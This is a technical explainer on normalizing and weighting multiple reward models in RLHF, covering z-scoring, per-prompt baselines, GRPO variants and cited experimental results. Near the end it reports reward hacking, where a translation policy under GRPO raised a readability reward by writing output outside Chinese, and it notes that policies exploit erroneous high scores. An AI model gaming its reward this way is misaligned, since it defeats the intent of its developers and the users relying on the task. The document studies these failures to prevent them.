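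In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarization work and described the procedure. They scored all the reference summaries, took the mean, and built it into the reward model's last layer as a bias. A bias cannot balance two reward models because it doesn't change the spread of either model's scores, but it does matter when the reward includes a fixed number. Their training code gives −1 to any summary that never reaches its end marker, which makes sense only if ordinary summaries score above −1. In one of their examples, a finished summary from the model before RLHF scored −3.4, so an unfinished one would have scored higher.

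The mean and standard deviation can both vary considerably between reward models trained with the same data and recipe. In the same work, Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each. At 2.8 billion parameters, the mean score on validation data varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4, more than the typical spread of one model's scores (1.36). At 6.9 billion parameters, the typical spread was 1.91. Without standardization, a developer who replaced the smaller model with the larger one in a sum would accidentally give the larger model about 40% more weight than the smaller one had.

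Preference data are another common source. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, estimates the expected reward with a separate network. Most open-source PPO code standardizes each new score with the mean and standard deviation from a calibration set, such as the reward model's own training pairs, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). These pairs are convenient because the developer already has them, but many different systems wrote the responses. In the Reddit data, the comparisons cover 47 different pairings of policies in the training split and 241 in the validation split.

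Such a mixture usually has a wider spread than one policy's responses. Widening every reward model's spread by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of the marginal weights, though it does change the size of the total relative to the KL penalty. If the factors differ, the ratio changes too. Suppose the preference data have twice the policy's spread in helpfulness but only 1.2 times its spread in harmlessness, because nearly all the systems in the mixture were about equally safe. Helpfulness then gets 0.6 times the intended weight relative to harmlessness.

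Samples from the reference policy seem to be the best default, because they avoid this problem, at least at the start of training, and the developer already has them from measuring the shares.

The current batch is the source of statistics closest to the policy. Some recent systems compute the mean and standard deviation within each group of responses, so the marginal weights differ from prompt to prompt. *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026) does this for four rewards in document reading, and *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) does it before applying weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes a compromise that subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

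A developer should standardize every term of the sum, including those that already have a natural scale. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use one such reward in *Rubric Curriculum RL* to train on creative writing and health questions. For each criterion, the reward is the share of comparisons that a response wins against the rest of its group. If the judge puts eight responses in a consistent order, these win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh and have a standard deviation of 0.33. Suppose a developer left this win rate unstandardized and added a second, standardized reward with a weight of 0.1. After weighting, the second reward would have about 0.3 times the spread of the first, three times what the weight suggests.

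### How many responses are enough

A standard deviation from a sample is itself an estimate. For roughly normal scores, its standard error as a fraction of the true value is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent scores.

| Scores in the sample | Error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 64 | 9% |
| 512 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

These errors change the marginal weights. A standard deviation estimate that is 27% too low raises the weight by 37%, and one that is 27% too high lowers it by 21%. The relative weight of two reward models depends on the ratio of their estimates. If the errors are independent, that ratio is off by about 3% with 1,000 responses and 38% with eight. A 3% error is far smaller than the uncertainty about what the weights should be.

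Long-tailed scores and repeated prompts both make the real error larger than the table shows. Reward scores often have long tails, as Christian and colleagues found for ten open reward models, and a few extreme scores can dominate the standard deviation. The error depends on the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is 3 for a normal distribution. At a kurtosis of 9, the error in a large sample is twice the table's value. Responses to the same prompt also tend to have similar scores. If most of the spread comes from differences between prompts, 1,000 responses to 125 prompts give an estimate little better than 125 independent scores would, for which the error is about 6%. If the only goal were a pooled standard deviation, one response to each of 1,000 prompts would give a more accurate estimate for the same effort.

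### Frozen and running statistics

A developer can compute the statistics once and freeze them, or keep updating them during training. Freezing them keeps the objective fixed, so the marginal weights stay at $w_k/\sigma_k$ and a reward of 0.5 means the same at step 10 and at step 1,000. But the spread of the policy's scores changes as the policy changes.

Suppose that in the running example, training makes the policy reliably helpful and the standard deviation of its helpfulness scores falls by half, from 2.236 to 1.118. Everything else stays the same, including the correlation of −0.4. With frozen statistics, the standardized helpfulness scores now have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the shares are

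$$s_{\text{help}} = \frac{0.25-0.2}{0.85} = 0.06, \qquad s_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1-0.2}{0.85} = 0.94.$$

Updating the statistics would bring both shares back to one half by doubling the marginal weight of helpfulness, a change nobody decided on. One point of harmlessness was worth 5 points of helpfulness at the start and would now be worth 2.5.

Whether this amplification is welcome depends on why the spread shrank. If the responses are all helpful, the small remaining differences may be mostly noise in the reward model, so there is little reason to amplify them. If the policy now refuses nearly everything, giving more weight to the few exceptions could help it recover. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so an automatic update would amplify the differences in both. Frozen statistics seem safer for learned reward models, provided that someone monitors the current spreads.

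Running statistics have a stronger case when the raw unit is bound to shrink. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) trains agents to explore by rewarding them for what they fail to predict, and such prediction errors fall as the agent learns. It keeps exponential moving averages of the rewards and of their squares. After each batch, with batch means $\bar r_c$ and $\overline{r^2_c}$,

$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,\bar r_c, \qquad q \leftarrow 0.99\,q + 0.01\,\overline{r^2_c}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q-m^2}.$$

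Both averages start at zero, so the code divides each by $1-0.99^c$ after $c$ batches to correct the early bias toward zero. It then divides the rewards by $\sigma$ without subtracting their mean. A batch's weight in the averages halves after 69 more batches. Averaging this slowly smooths out sampling error, but in a run of a few hundred steps the estimate will always lag somewhat behind the policy.

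An alternative is to weight all past batches equally. *DCPO* (2025) gives the update for pooling new rewards with old ones. After $i$ batches of equal size,

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \frac{1}{i}\left(\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + (i-1)\,\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \frac{i-1}{i}\,(\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}})^2\right).$$

The last term matters when there are several reward models, because it counts any movement of the mean as spread. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 throughout training, while their mean rises steadily from 0 to 4 because training is working. The pooled variance ends at $1 + 4^2/12 = 2.33$ and the standard deviation at 1.53, so this reward model loses about a third of its marginal weight. Pooling therefore reduces the weight of whichever quality improves fastest. A moving average has the same fault to a lesser degree, since it discounts older means.

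Subtracting a running mean keeps the average standardized score near zero no matter how much the policy improves, so developers who use one should also log the raw scores.

### Outliers and clipping

A single extreme score can change the balance among all the other responses. If A's helpfulness in the example rises from 6 to 16 and nothing else changes, the mean of the helpfulness scores rises from 3 to 5.5 and their standard deviation from 2.236 to 6.225.

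| Response | Helpfulness | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 (was 6) | 0 | 0.345 |
| B | 4 | 0.894 | 0.206 |
| C | 2 | 0.894 | 0.780 |
| D | 0 | −1.789 | −1.331 |

B and C were tied, and now C is well ahead, although their raw scores haven't changed. The marginal weight of helpfulness has fallen from 0.447 to 0.161, so B's 2 extra points of helpfulness add only 0.32 to its total, while C's extra harmlessness adds 0.89. One point of harmlessness is now worth almost 14 points of helpfulness. This change doesn't show up in the variance shares, which are still one half each, as they must be for two standardized scores with equal weights.

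The damage is this large because the calibration set has only four responses. In a set of 1,000 with the same mean and spread, the same change to one score would raise the standard deviation by about 1.6%. Frozen statistics would keep B and C tied, because a new outlier doesn't change them. A would then have a standardized helpfulness of $(16-3)/2.236 = 5.81$ and a sum of 4.47. But in GRPO, this would raise the group's mean to 1.12, above B's and C's sums of 0.894, so the update would make both responses slightly less likely.

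Clipping limits this effect by replacing any standardized score above $\delta$ with $\delta$ and any score below $-\delta$ with $-\delta$. With $\delta = 3$, A's sum drops to 1.66 and the group's mean to 0.41, and B and C again have positive advantages. Clipping after standardizing doesn't correct a standard deviation that the outlier has already inflated, so a developer who computes statistics from small batches should limit the raw scores first or use a measure of spread that ignores extremes, such as the median distance from the median. For the helpfulness scores, this distance is 2 both before and after the change to A.

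Clipping keeps the marginal weight at $w_k/\sigma_k$ within the limits and reduces it to zero outside them, so the policy gains nothing from score changes beyond a limit. If scores are normally distributed, limits of ±3 standard deviations affect 0.3% of responses, and limits of ±1 affect 32%. Limits of ±0.3 affect 76%, so most scores then show little more than whether a response was above or below the mean.

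However, clipping is safer at the top of the scale than at the bottom. An extremely high score is often an error that the policy has learned to exploit, so ignoring the excess does little harm. An extremely low harmlessness score may be correct. With a lower limit of −3, a rude answer that scores −3 and usable instructions for a weapon that score −8 count as equally bad. For a harmlessness model, it is reasonable to clip only the top, or at least to set the lower limit much further out.

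### Whitening in RLHF code

Many code libraries have a function called `whiten`, and the name misleads people who know the term from statistics, where whitening several variables also removes the correlations between them. The version that Huang and colleagues reproduce from Ziegler and colleagues' code only standardizes one array of numbers, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In the four-response example, it would leave the correlation at −0.4.

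The function has an option to add the mean back afterwards. In symbols, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$r' = \frac{r-m}{s} + m = \frac{r}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The helpfulness scores 6, 4, 2 and 0 become 4.34, 3.45, 2.55 and 1.66, which still average 3. PPO code that whitens rewards uses this option. It applies the function to the rewards of individual tokens. Each token's reward includes a small KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. The code has already added the scores and penalties together by then, so whitening cannot change the balance between reward models.

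Standardizing the rewards can change the length of responses. The last term in the formula is a constant that every token receives, so depending on the signs, it acts as a small bonus or a small penalty for each extra token. Huang and colleagues trained summarizers with and without whitened rewards. Whitening led to shorter summaries, which an AI judge preferred less often, but at equal length the two versions did about equally well. The per-token constant is one possible reason for the shorter summaries, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

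### Llama 2's reward formula

Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known system with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and its formula includes a whitening step, so it may look like an example of the method in this section. It isn't one. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, never add the two scores. For each response they choose one of them:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \tilde R_c = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c)\big).$$

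$R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores, which a logistic function has mapped to values between 0 and 1. The tag marks prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged by the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), and the threshold caught 55% of the unsafe responses (recall). The logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, reverses the logistic function. Touvron and colleagues then whiten the result for stability and a proper balance with the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

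Whitening thus applies one mean and one standard deviation to a mixture of safety and helpfulness scores, so any difference in scale between them remains. Suppose half the prompts in a batch use safety scores with a standard deviation of 3 (after the logit), and the other half use helpfulness scores with a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean. The standard deviation of the mixture is $\sqrt{(9+1)/2} = 2.24$. After whitening, the two halves have standard deviations of 1.34 and 0.45, still a ratio of three to one, and the safety prompts influence the policy about three times as strongly.

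The formula switches between reward models, so it also compares their scores directly. Take two responses to an untagged prompt. One has a safety score of 0.14, so the formula uses that score, whose logit is −1.82. The other is safe, so the formula uses its helpfulness score of 0.10, whose logit is −2.20. The response that the safety model flagged gets the higher reward. Whitening preserves this order, as would any single mean and standard deviation. A developer who wanted to keep the switch could standardize the two logits separately before choosing between them. The means would then matter as well as the standard deviations, because the choice determines which mean is subtracted.

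The imbalance may not have been large in practice. Llama 2's chat models improved on both qualities over successive rounds of training, as judged by Meta's own reward models and GPT-4.

### Rewards for parts of a response

Global standardizing assumes one score per response. Yin and colleagues tested a reward model that instead scores each short segment of a response, typically a few words long. PPO maximizes the sum of the segment scores. They trained Phi3-mini Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with four ways of normalizing the scores. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

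| Normalization of segment scores | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 18.89% | 25.1% |
| None | 19.64% | 29.9% |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.34% | 31.3% |
| Statistics of each response's last segment | 20.30% | 29.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation that depend on position | 31.05% | 34.0% |

On AlpacaEval, normalizing with global statistics did worse than not normalizing, and worse than not training at all. Yin and colleagues attribute this to opening phrases such as greetings, which carry little information and tend to score low. Subtracting the global mean makes their scores strongly negative, so the policy learns to drop them. They call the resulting model an "impolite LM".

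The arithmetic shows why a shift that is harmless for whole responses does damage here. For a response with $T$ segments, the standardized total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - T\mu\right).$$

Standardizing subtracts $\mu$ from each segment's reward, so the shift in the response's total reward depends on the number of segments, $T$, which the policy controls. Any segment that scores below the average lowers the total, so the policy can raise the total by leaving that segment out.

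Their remedy is to fit the mean and standard deviation as functions of a segment's relative position $p$, which runs from just above 0 to 1 at the end of the response. Each is a straight line in $\log p$, estimated from 60,000 examples of preference data. A greeting is then scored relative to other openings instead of to the substance of the answer. The gain is large on AlpacaEval but smaller on Arena-Hard, where global statistics did slightly better than no standardization, so the evidence against global statistics is more mixed than the AlpacaEval figures suggest. The experiment used only one reward model. Separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness would each need their own pair of lines, since the two rewards are unlikely to vary over the course of a response in the same way.

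## Subtract a baseline for each prompt

One mean for all prompts leaves each prompt's arbitrary offset $C(x)$ in the scores. A per-prompt baseline removes it. The baseline is a number $b_k(x)$ that a developer subtracts from every score that reward model $k$ gives to responses to the prompt $x$:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\big(r_k(x,y) - b_k(x)\big).$$

If $b_k(x)$ is the average score of several responses to the same prompt, it contains the same offset as each response's score, so subtracting it removes the offset. A score of −9 on a prompt with an average of −10 becomes 1, and a score of 4 on a prompt with an average of 6 becomes −2.

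The marginal weight of each reward model is still $w_k$, so a baseline alone cannot correct an imbalance between reward models. In an ablation described later, centering alone changed nothing. The baseline is subtracted here so that the next step estimates the spread correctly.

### What the subtraction does to training

Policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO and GRPO, sample a response and move the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. On average the baseline adds nothing to this step, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1:

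$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose the policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and a single parameter shifts probability from the second to the first. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. If their scores are 11 and 10, one sample gives a step of either 5.5 or −5. The average step is 0.25, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation is 5.25, so it takes 441 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, either sample gives a step of exactly 0.25.

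The optimal policy stays the same too, because it depends only on score differences within a prompt. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also proves this.

### Center first, then estimate the spread

As noted earlier, a standard deviation pooled over prompts also includes differences between them, which cannot guide the choice between responses. The variance of a reward model's scores over all prompts and responses splits into

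$$\mathrm{Var}(r_k) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_k \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r_k \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and 3 between them, their global standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+9} = 3.16$. Z-scoring then divides the differences within each prompt by 3.16, which leaves the reward model with 32% of its intended weight. A second reward model with the same spread within prompts and none between them would keep its full weight. If the two are uncorrelated and the developer meant them to count equally, the first contributes only 9% of the variance within a prompt and the second contributes 91%.

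Suppose the calibration set in the running example also has a second prompt, whose four responses have the same harmlessness scores as A to D but helpfulness scores 10 points higher. The pooled standard deviation of helpfulness then rises from 2.236 to 5.477, while that of harmlessness stays at 0.447.

| Response | Advantage, pooled spread | Advantage, centered first |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.87 | 0 |
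| B | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| C | 1.26 | 0.82 |
| D | −1.09 | −1.63 |

With the pooled spread, helpfulness has a variance share of 0.4%, although both nominal weights are 1. GRPO later removes the 10-point offset by subtracting the group mean, but the division has already shrunk the differences in helpfulness.

The remedy is to center by prompt and then compute one standard deviation per reward model from the centered scores:

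$$z_k(x,y_i) = \frac{r_k(x,y_i) - \bar r_k(x)}{s_k}, \qquad s_k^2 = \text{mean of } \big(r_k - \bar r_k(x)\big)^2 \text{ over all prompts and responses}.$$

The marginal weight is $w_k/s_k$ on every prompt. With groups of $K$ responses, $s_k$ is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$, about 13% for groups of four. This factor is the same for every reward model, so it doesn't affect their relative weights.

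### Which baseline to subtract

The zero-average argument above holds only if the baseline does not depend on the response it applies to. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that a baseline may use the prompt and anything independent of the sampled response.

| Baseline | Number subtracted | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | Average score of all $K$ responses in the group | None, if the algorithm samples groups anyway |
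| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | Average score of the other $K-1$ responses | The same |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | Score of the response built from the likeliest token at each step | One more response per prompt at every step |
| Reference responses (contrastive rewards) | Average score of $k$ stored responses from the starting model | $k$ responses per prompt, once |
| Learned value function | A network's prediction of the reward | A second network to train |
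| Log-partition (MPO) | $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$ | Many reference samples, or one trained policy per reward model |

The group mean breaks the condition, because it includes the response's own score. Lambert explains that leaving this score out makes the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. The difference turns out to be small. As Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, note, the two advantages differ only by a constant factor:

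$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\Big).$$

Response A has a helpfulness score of 6, which is 3 above the group mean and 4 above the mean of the other three responses. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives three quarters of the value that subtracting the mean of the other three gives. If every group has the same size, this factor works like a slightly lower learning rate.

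Both means are noisy in small groups. The leave-one-out baseline raises the variance of an advantage by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, which is 2 for pairs, 1.33 for groups of four and 1.14 for groups of eight. Training also has to wait for the slowest response in each group.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared RLOO with a single moving average of the reward over all prompts, which cannot remove $C(x)$. The figures are win rates against reference texts, judged by GPT-4.

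| Task and base model | One moving average | RLOO, 2 responses | RLOO, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.7% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% | 47.6% | 43.7% |
| Dialogue, Llama 7B | 55.3% | 62.2% | 64.1% |

RLOO won every comparison, but it also trained on two or four responses per prompt, so the baseline may not deserve all the credit.

One way to reduce the noise is to pull each prompt's mean toward the mean of all prompts. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) reports that this lowers gradient variance by 11% to 67% compared with RLOO on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The method seems a poor fit for learned reward models, because a Bradley-Terry score, unlike a pass rate, doesn't mean the same thing on every prompt. Moving the baseline 20% of the way toward the overall mean would leave 20% of the offset differences between prompts in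 the scores.

ReMax doesn't need a group of sampled responses to compute its baseline. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives its formula, in which the baseline $b$ is the reward of one greedily decoded response. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, but the response's score can be far from the average. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's scores on a prompt, the mean squared advantage is $\sigma^2 + (\mu-b)^2$. A greedy response that scores one standard deviation above average therefore doubles the mean squared advantage compared with a baseline equal to $\mu$, and most sampled responses get a negative advantage.

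Contrastive rewards use a baseline computed before training. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five responses per prompt from the starting model, stored their scores, and subtracted the average from the reward during PPO. On helpfulness prompts, their policy's win rate against ordinary PPO exceeded its loss rate by 2.9 percentage points with one stored response, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On harmlessness prompts the margins were 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7, with no clear trend. Each comparison used about 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points. The baseline also becomes outdated, because a policy that improves will eventually beat it with almost every response.

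Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a penalty on prompts where the reward model is uncertain. That is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because subtracting a function of the prompt doesn't change the average gradient. Lower noise or the rescaling they added seems a more likely explanation. They multiplied the centered reward by the running mean of the raw reward divided by the running mean of the centered reward, and this ratio depends on the raw reward's arbitrary offset. With means of 2 and 0.5, the multiplier is 4. Adding 10 to every raw score raises it to 24, while shifting the scores so that the raw mean is −3 makes it −6, which reverses the sign of the reward. This makes the step unsuitable for a sum of reward models.

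A learned value function needs only one response per prompt, and its prediction can change over the course of the response. But *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training one as notoriously unstable, and the network is typically as large as the policy. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments with a four-billion-parameter model, an ordinary value function beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on predicting what programs do. When the network also received the group's other responses and their rewards as input, it beat the group mean on the program task too. With Bradley-Terry scores, the network also has to learn $C(x)$ from data, whereas a group mean cancels it exactly.

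### MPO's normalization

The log-partition baseline comes from the formula for the optimal policy. If $\pi_k$ is the optimal policy for reward model $k$ alone, then

$$r_k(x,y) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}\Big] = \beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For large $\beta$ the baseline is close to the mean score, and for small $\beta$ it is close to the maximum. With $\beta = 0.1$ and helpfulness scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, the baseline is 5.86. If the sample had missed response A, which scores 6, it would be 3.89. When $\beta$ is small, an estimate from a few samples therefore depends almost entirely on whether they include the best response.

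Wang and colleagues avoid the estimate by training one policy per reward and computing the right-hand side from that policy's probabilities. They then multiply the policies together, $\pi^* \propto \prod_k \pi_k^{\lambda_k}$, with weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to 1, and need no further reinforcement learning. The normalization only shifts the rewards, although Wang and colleagues describe it as putting them on a shared scale. It guarantees that, on any prompt, no reward model's normalized scores all lie below another's, but a reward model with ten times the spread of another still has ten times the spread afterwards.

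The main MPO experiment combined helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and AI judges compared each policy with the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.5$, the lowest of the three win rates was 53.1% for MPO and 46.1% for a PPO policy trained to maximize the worst of three z-scored rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, the lowest win rates were 46.3% and 44.6%. The two methods differ in training as well as normalization, so the gap is weak evidence about the baseline's effect.

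### REINFORCE++ and the spread of the whole batch

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, recommend the same order, centering within the group and then dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They object to GRPO's division by the group's own spread because a response's score also enters its own denominator. For normally distributed scores with variance $\sigma^2$, in a group of $N$ responses, they show that a response whose score is $\epsilon$ above or below the true mean has an expected squared denominator of

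$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2 \mid \epsilon\big] = \frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\epsilon^2.$$

In a group of four, the square root of this is $0.75\sigma$ for an average response and $1.5\sigma$ for one three standard deviations from the mean. The exceptional response therefore gets about half the advantage that a fixed denominator would give it. With 1,024 responses, the two denominators differ by 0.4%. The theorem is stated more strongly than it needs to be, since it counts any change of scale as bias, even division by the true $\sigma$, when the real problem is that the denominator depends on $\epsilon$.

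The name covers two algorithms, and only one centers rewards by prompt. The basic version samples one response per prompt and standardizes with the batch's mean and standard deviation, so the standard deviation it divides by includes variation between prompts. On a chat benchmark it scored 46.7, against 46.8 for GRPO with four responses per prompt, 44.6 for RLOO and 45.1 for ReMax. A per-prompt baseline is evidently not essential with a single reward model, because an inflated standard deviation only makes the steps smaller. When several rewards are added, it also changes how much each one contributes to the sum.

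The version with a group baseline averaged 24.1% on five sets of competition mathematics problems that a model solved with Python tools, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. About 70% of the lead over GRPO comes from one of the five sets, and the KL penalty also differed. According to Hu and colleagues, ScaleRL, an outside study that used 16,000 hours of GPU time, found batch-level normalization "slightly superior" to GRPO's. None of these experiments tests how to balance several learned reward models. Hu and colleagues' formula applies to the total score, so a developer who wants to balance several models must center and divide each model's scores separately before adding them.

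### When the baseline changes the result

So far, the scores have gone straight into a weighted sum. With a nonlinear step, such as a minimum, a cap or an exponential, the choice of baseline changes the objective. Suppose a developer rewards each response by the lower of its two scores, so that a high score on one quality can't make up for a low score on the other. The table applies this rule to the four responses with different baselines.

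| Response | Raw scores | Minus group means | Minus scores of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −0.6 | **0** |
| B | 0.2 | **0.2** | −2 |
| C | **0.6** | −1 | −4 |
| D | −0.2 | −3 | −6 |

The winning response, in bold, is C, B or A depending on the baseline. The last column shows what ReMax would give if A were the greedy response. With raw scores, the harmlessness score is always the minimum, so helpfulness has no influence. Wang and colleagues normalize partly to prevent this.

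Rules that compare responses across prompts need a baseline for each prompt, because without one they mostly select responses from prompts that score high overall. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) tested one method that weights generated images by $e^{0.2r}$, where $r$ is the reward, and another that keeps only images above a percentile of the scores. They computed the weights and the percentile separately for each prompt. If they had pooled the prompts, adding 10 to every score for one prompt would have multiplied the weights of its images by 7.4, regardless of their quality.

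A safety threshold, however, depends on absolute scores. If four unsafe responses have safety scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, subtracting their mean makes two of the scores positive, and a cutoff at zero would let those two responses through. Llama 2's cutoff of 0.15 works only on uncentered scores.

Noise in the baseline also matters more before a nonlinear step, because it no longer averages out. The mean of four responses has a standard error of half a standard deviation, which is enough to move many scores across a cap or a cutoff. Stored reference responses are probably a better choice in this case, because using sixteen of them halves the error and the developer only has to generate and score them once.

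## Divide by the spread within each prompt, before or after adding

After centering the scores by prompt, many recent systems divide them by a standard deviation computed separately from the responses to each prompt. This needs no calibration set, and the standard deviations update as the policy changes. Whether it corrects an imbalance between reward models depends on if the division comes before or after the addition.

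GRPO adds first. With $\sigma_R(x)$ for the standard deviation of the totals in a group, and a bar for a group mean, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R(x)} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_R(x)}\big(r_k(x,y_i)-\bar r_k(x)\big).$$

All reward models share one denominator, so the ratio of their marginal weights is still the ratio of their nominal weights.

Normalizing each reward before adding gives each reward model its own denominator:

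$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\big(r_k(x,y_i)-\bar r_k(x)\big).$$

The marginal weight is now $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, which differs from prompt to prompt. If the harmlessness scores spread twice as widely on one prompt as on another, a point of harmlessness counts half as much on the first prompt.

In the running example, normalizing first gives the same sums as global standardizing, because the four responses were also the calibration set. The two methods differ only when there are several prompts.

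The formula $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$ treats the group's statistics as fixed, although each response's score helps determine them. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, work out the full derivative for rewards normalized before adding:

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial r_k(x,y_i)} = \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\left(1-\frac{1}{G}-\frac{z_{k,i}^2}{G}\right),$$

where $G$ is the group size and $z_{k,i}$ the standardized score. For response A's helpfulness, $z$ is 1.342 and the bracket is 0.30, so an extra point of helpfulness raises A's advantage by 0.134 instead of 0.447. In a group of 16, the bracket is 0.94 for a response at the group mean, and the simple formula is close enough for all but outliers.

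### MO-GRPO's two theorems

The method in *MO-GRPO* normalizes each reward within the group and adds the results with equal weights. Two theorems give the correlation between a reward and the advantage. Under GRPO with equal weights it is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k,A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_R},$$

and under MO-GRPO, with $K$ rewards, it is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k,A) = \frac{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\rho_{jk}}{\sqrt{K+\sum_j\sum_{l\neq j}\rho_{jl}}}.$$

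The theorems assume an infinitely large group, but both formulas also hold exactly for a small group if its own variances and correlations go into them. In the running example, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of $4.6/(2.236\times 2.098) = 0.98$ with helpfulness and $-0.2/(0.447\times 2.098) = -0.21$ with harmlessness. MO-GRPO gives

$$\frac{1-0.4}{\sqrt{2-0.8}} = 0.548$$

for each. With two reward models the correlations are always equal. With three or more, a reward that correlates with the others gets a higher value.

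A third theorem covers Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the spread. Its correlations are the same as GRPO's, because multiplying all the advantages in a group by one positive number doesn't change a correlation. Dropping GRPO's division therefore doesn't correct for unequal scales.

### Translations that left the target language

The main experiments in *MO-GRPO* trained small language models to translate English into text that is easy to read. The two rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and a readability score. Before training, the three-billion-parameter Llama model's Chinese translations had readability scores with 11 to 24 times the standard deviation of their BLEURT scores on three of the four kinds of test text. These figures pool many sentences, so they are only a guide to the spread within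 a prompt. At a ratio of 11, if the two rewards were uncorrelated, BLEURT would supply less than 1% of the variance of their sum.

Under GRPO, the model raised its readability score by writing text that was not in the target language, Chinese. The table shows how often the Llama model's output was not Chinese, and how often GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to those of the untrained model. In the patched version, the readability reward included a large penalty for text that a language detector did not recognize as Chinese.

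| Training | Not Chinese | Win rate | Not Chinese, patched reward | Win rate, patched reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

With the original reward, training either helped or did serious harm, depending on the method. All three methods worked with the patched reward, and MO-GRPO's lead shrank to a few points. So the damage came from both a readability score that was high for text in the wrong language and a sum in which accuracy counted for almost nothing. Correcting either one prevented most of the damage.

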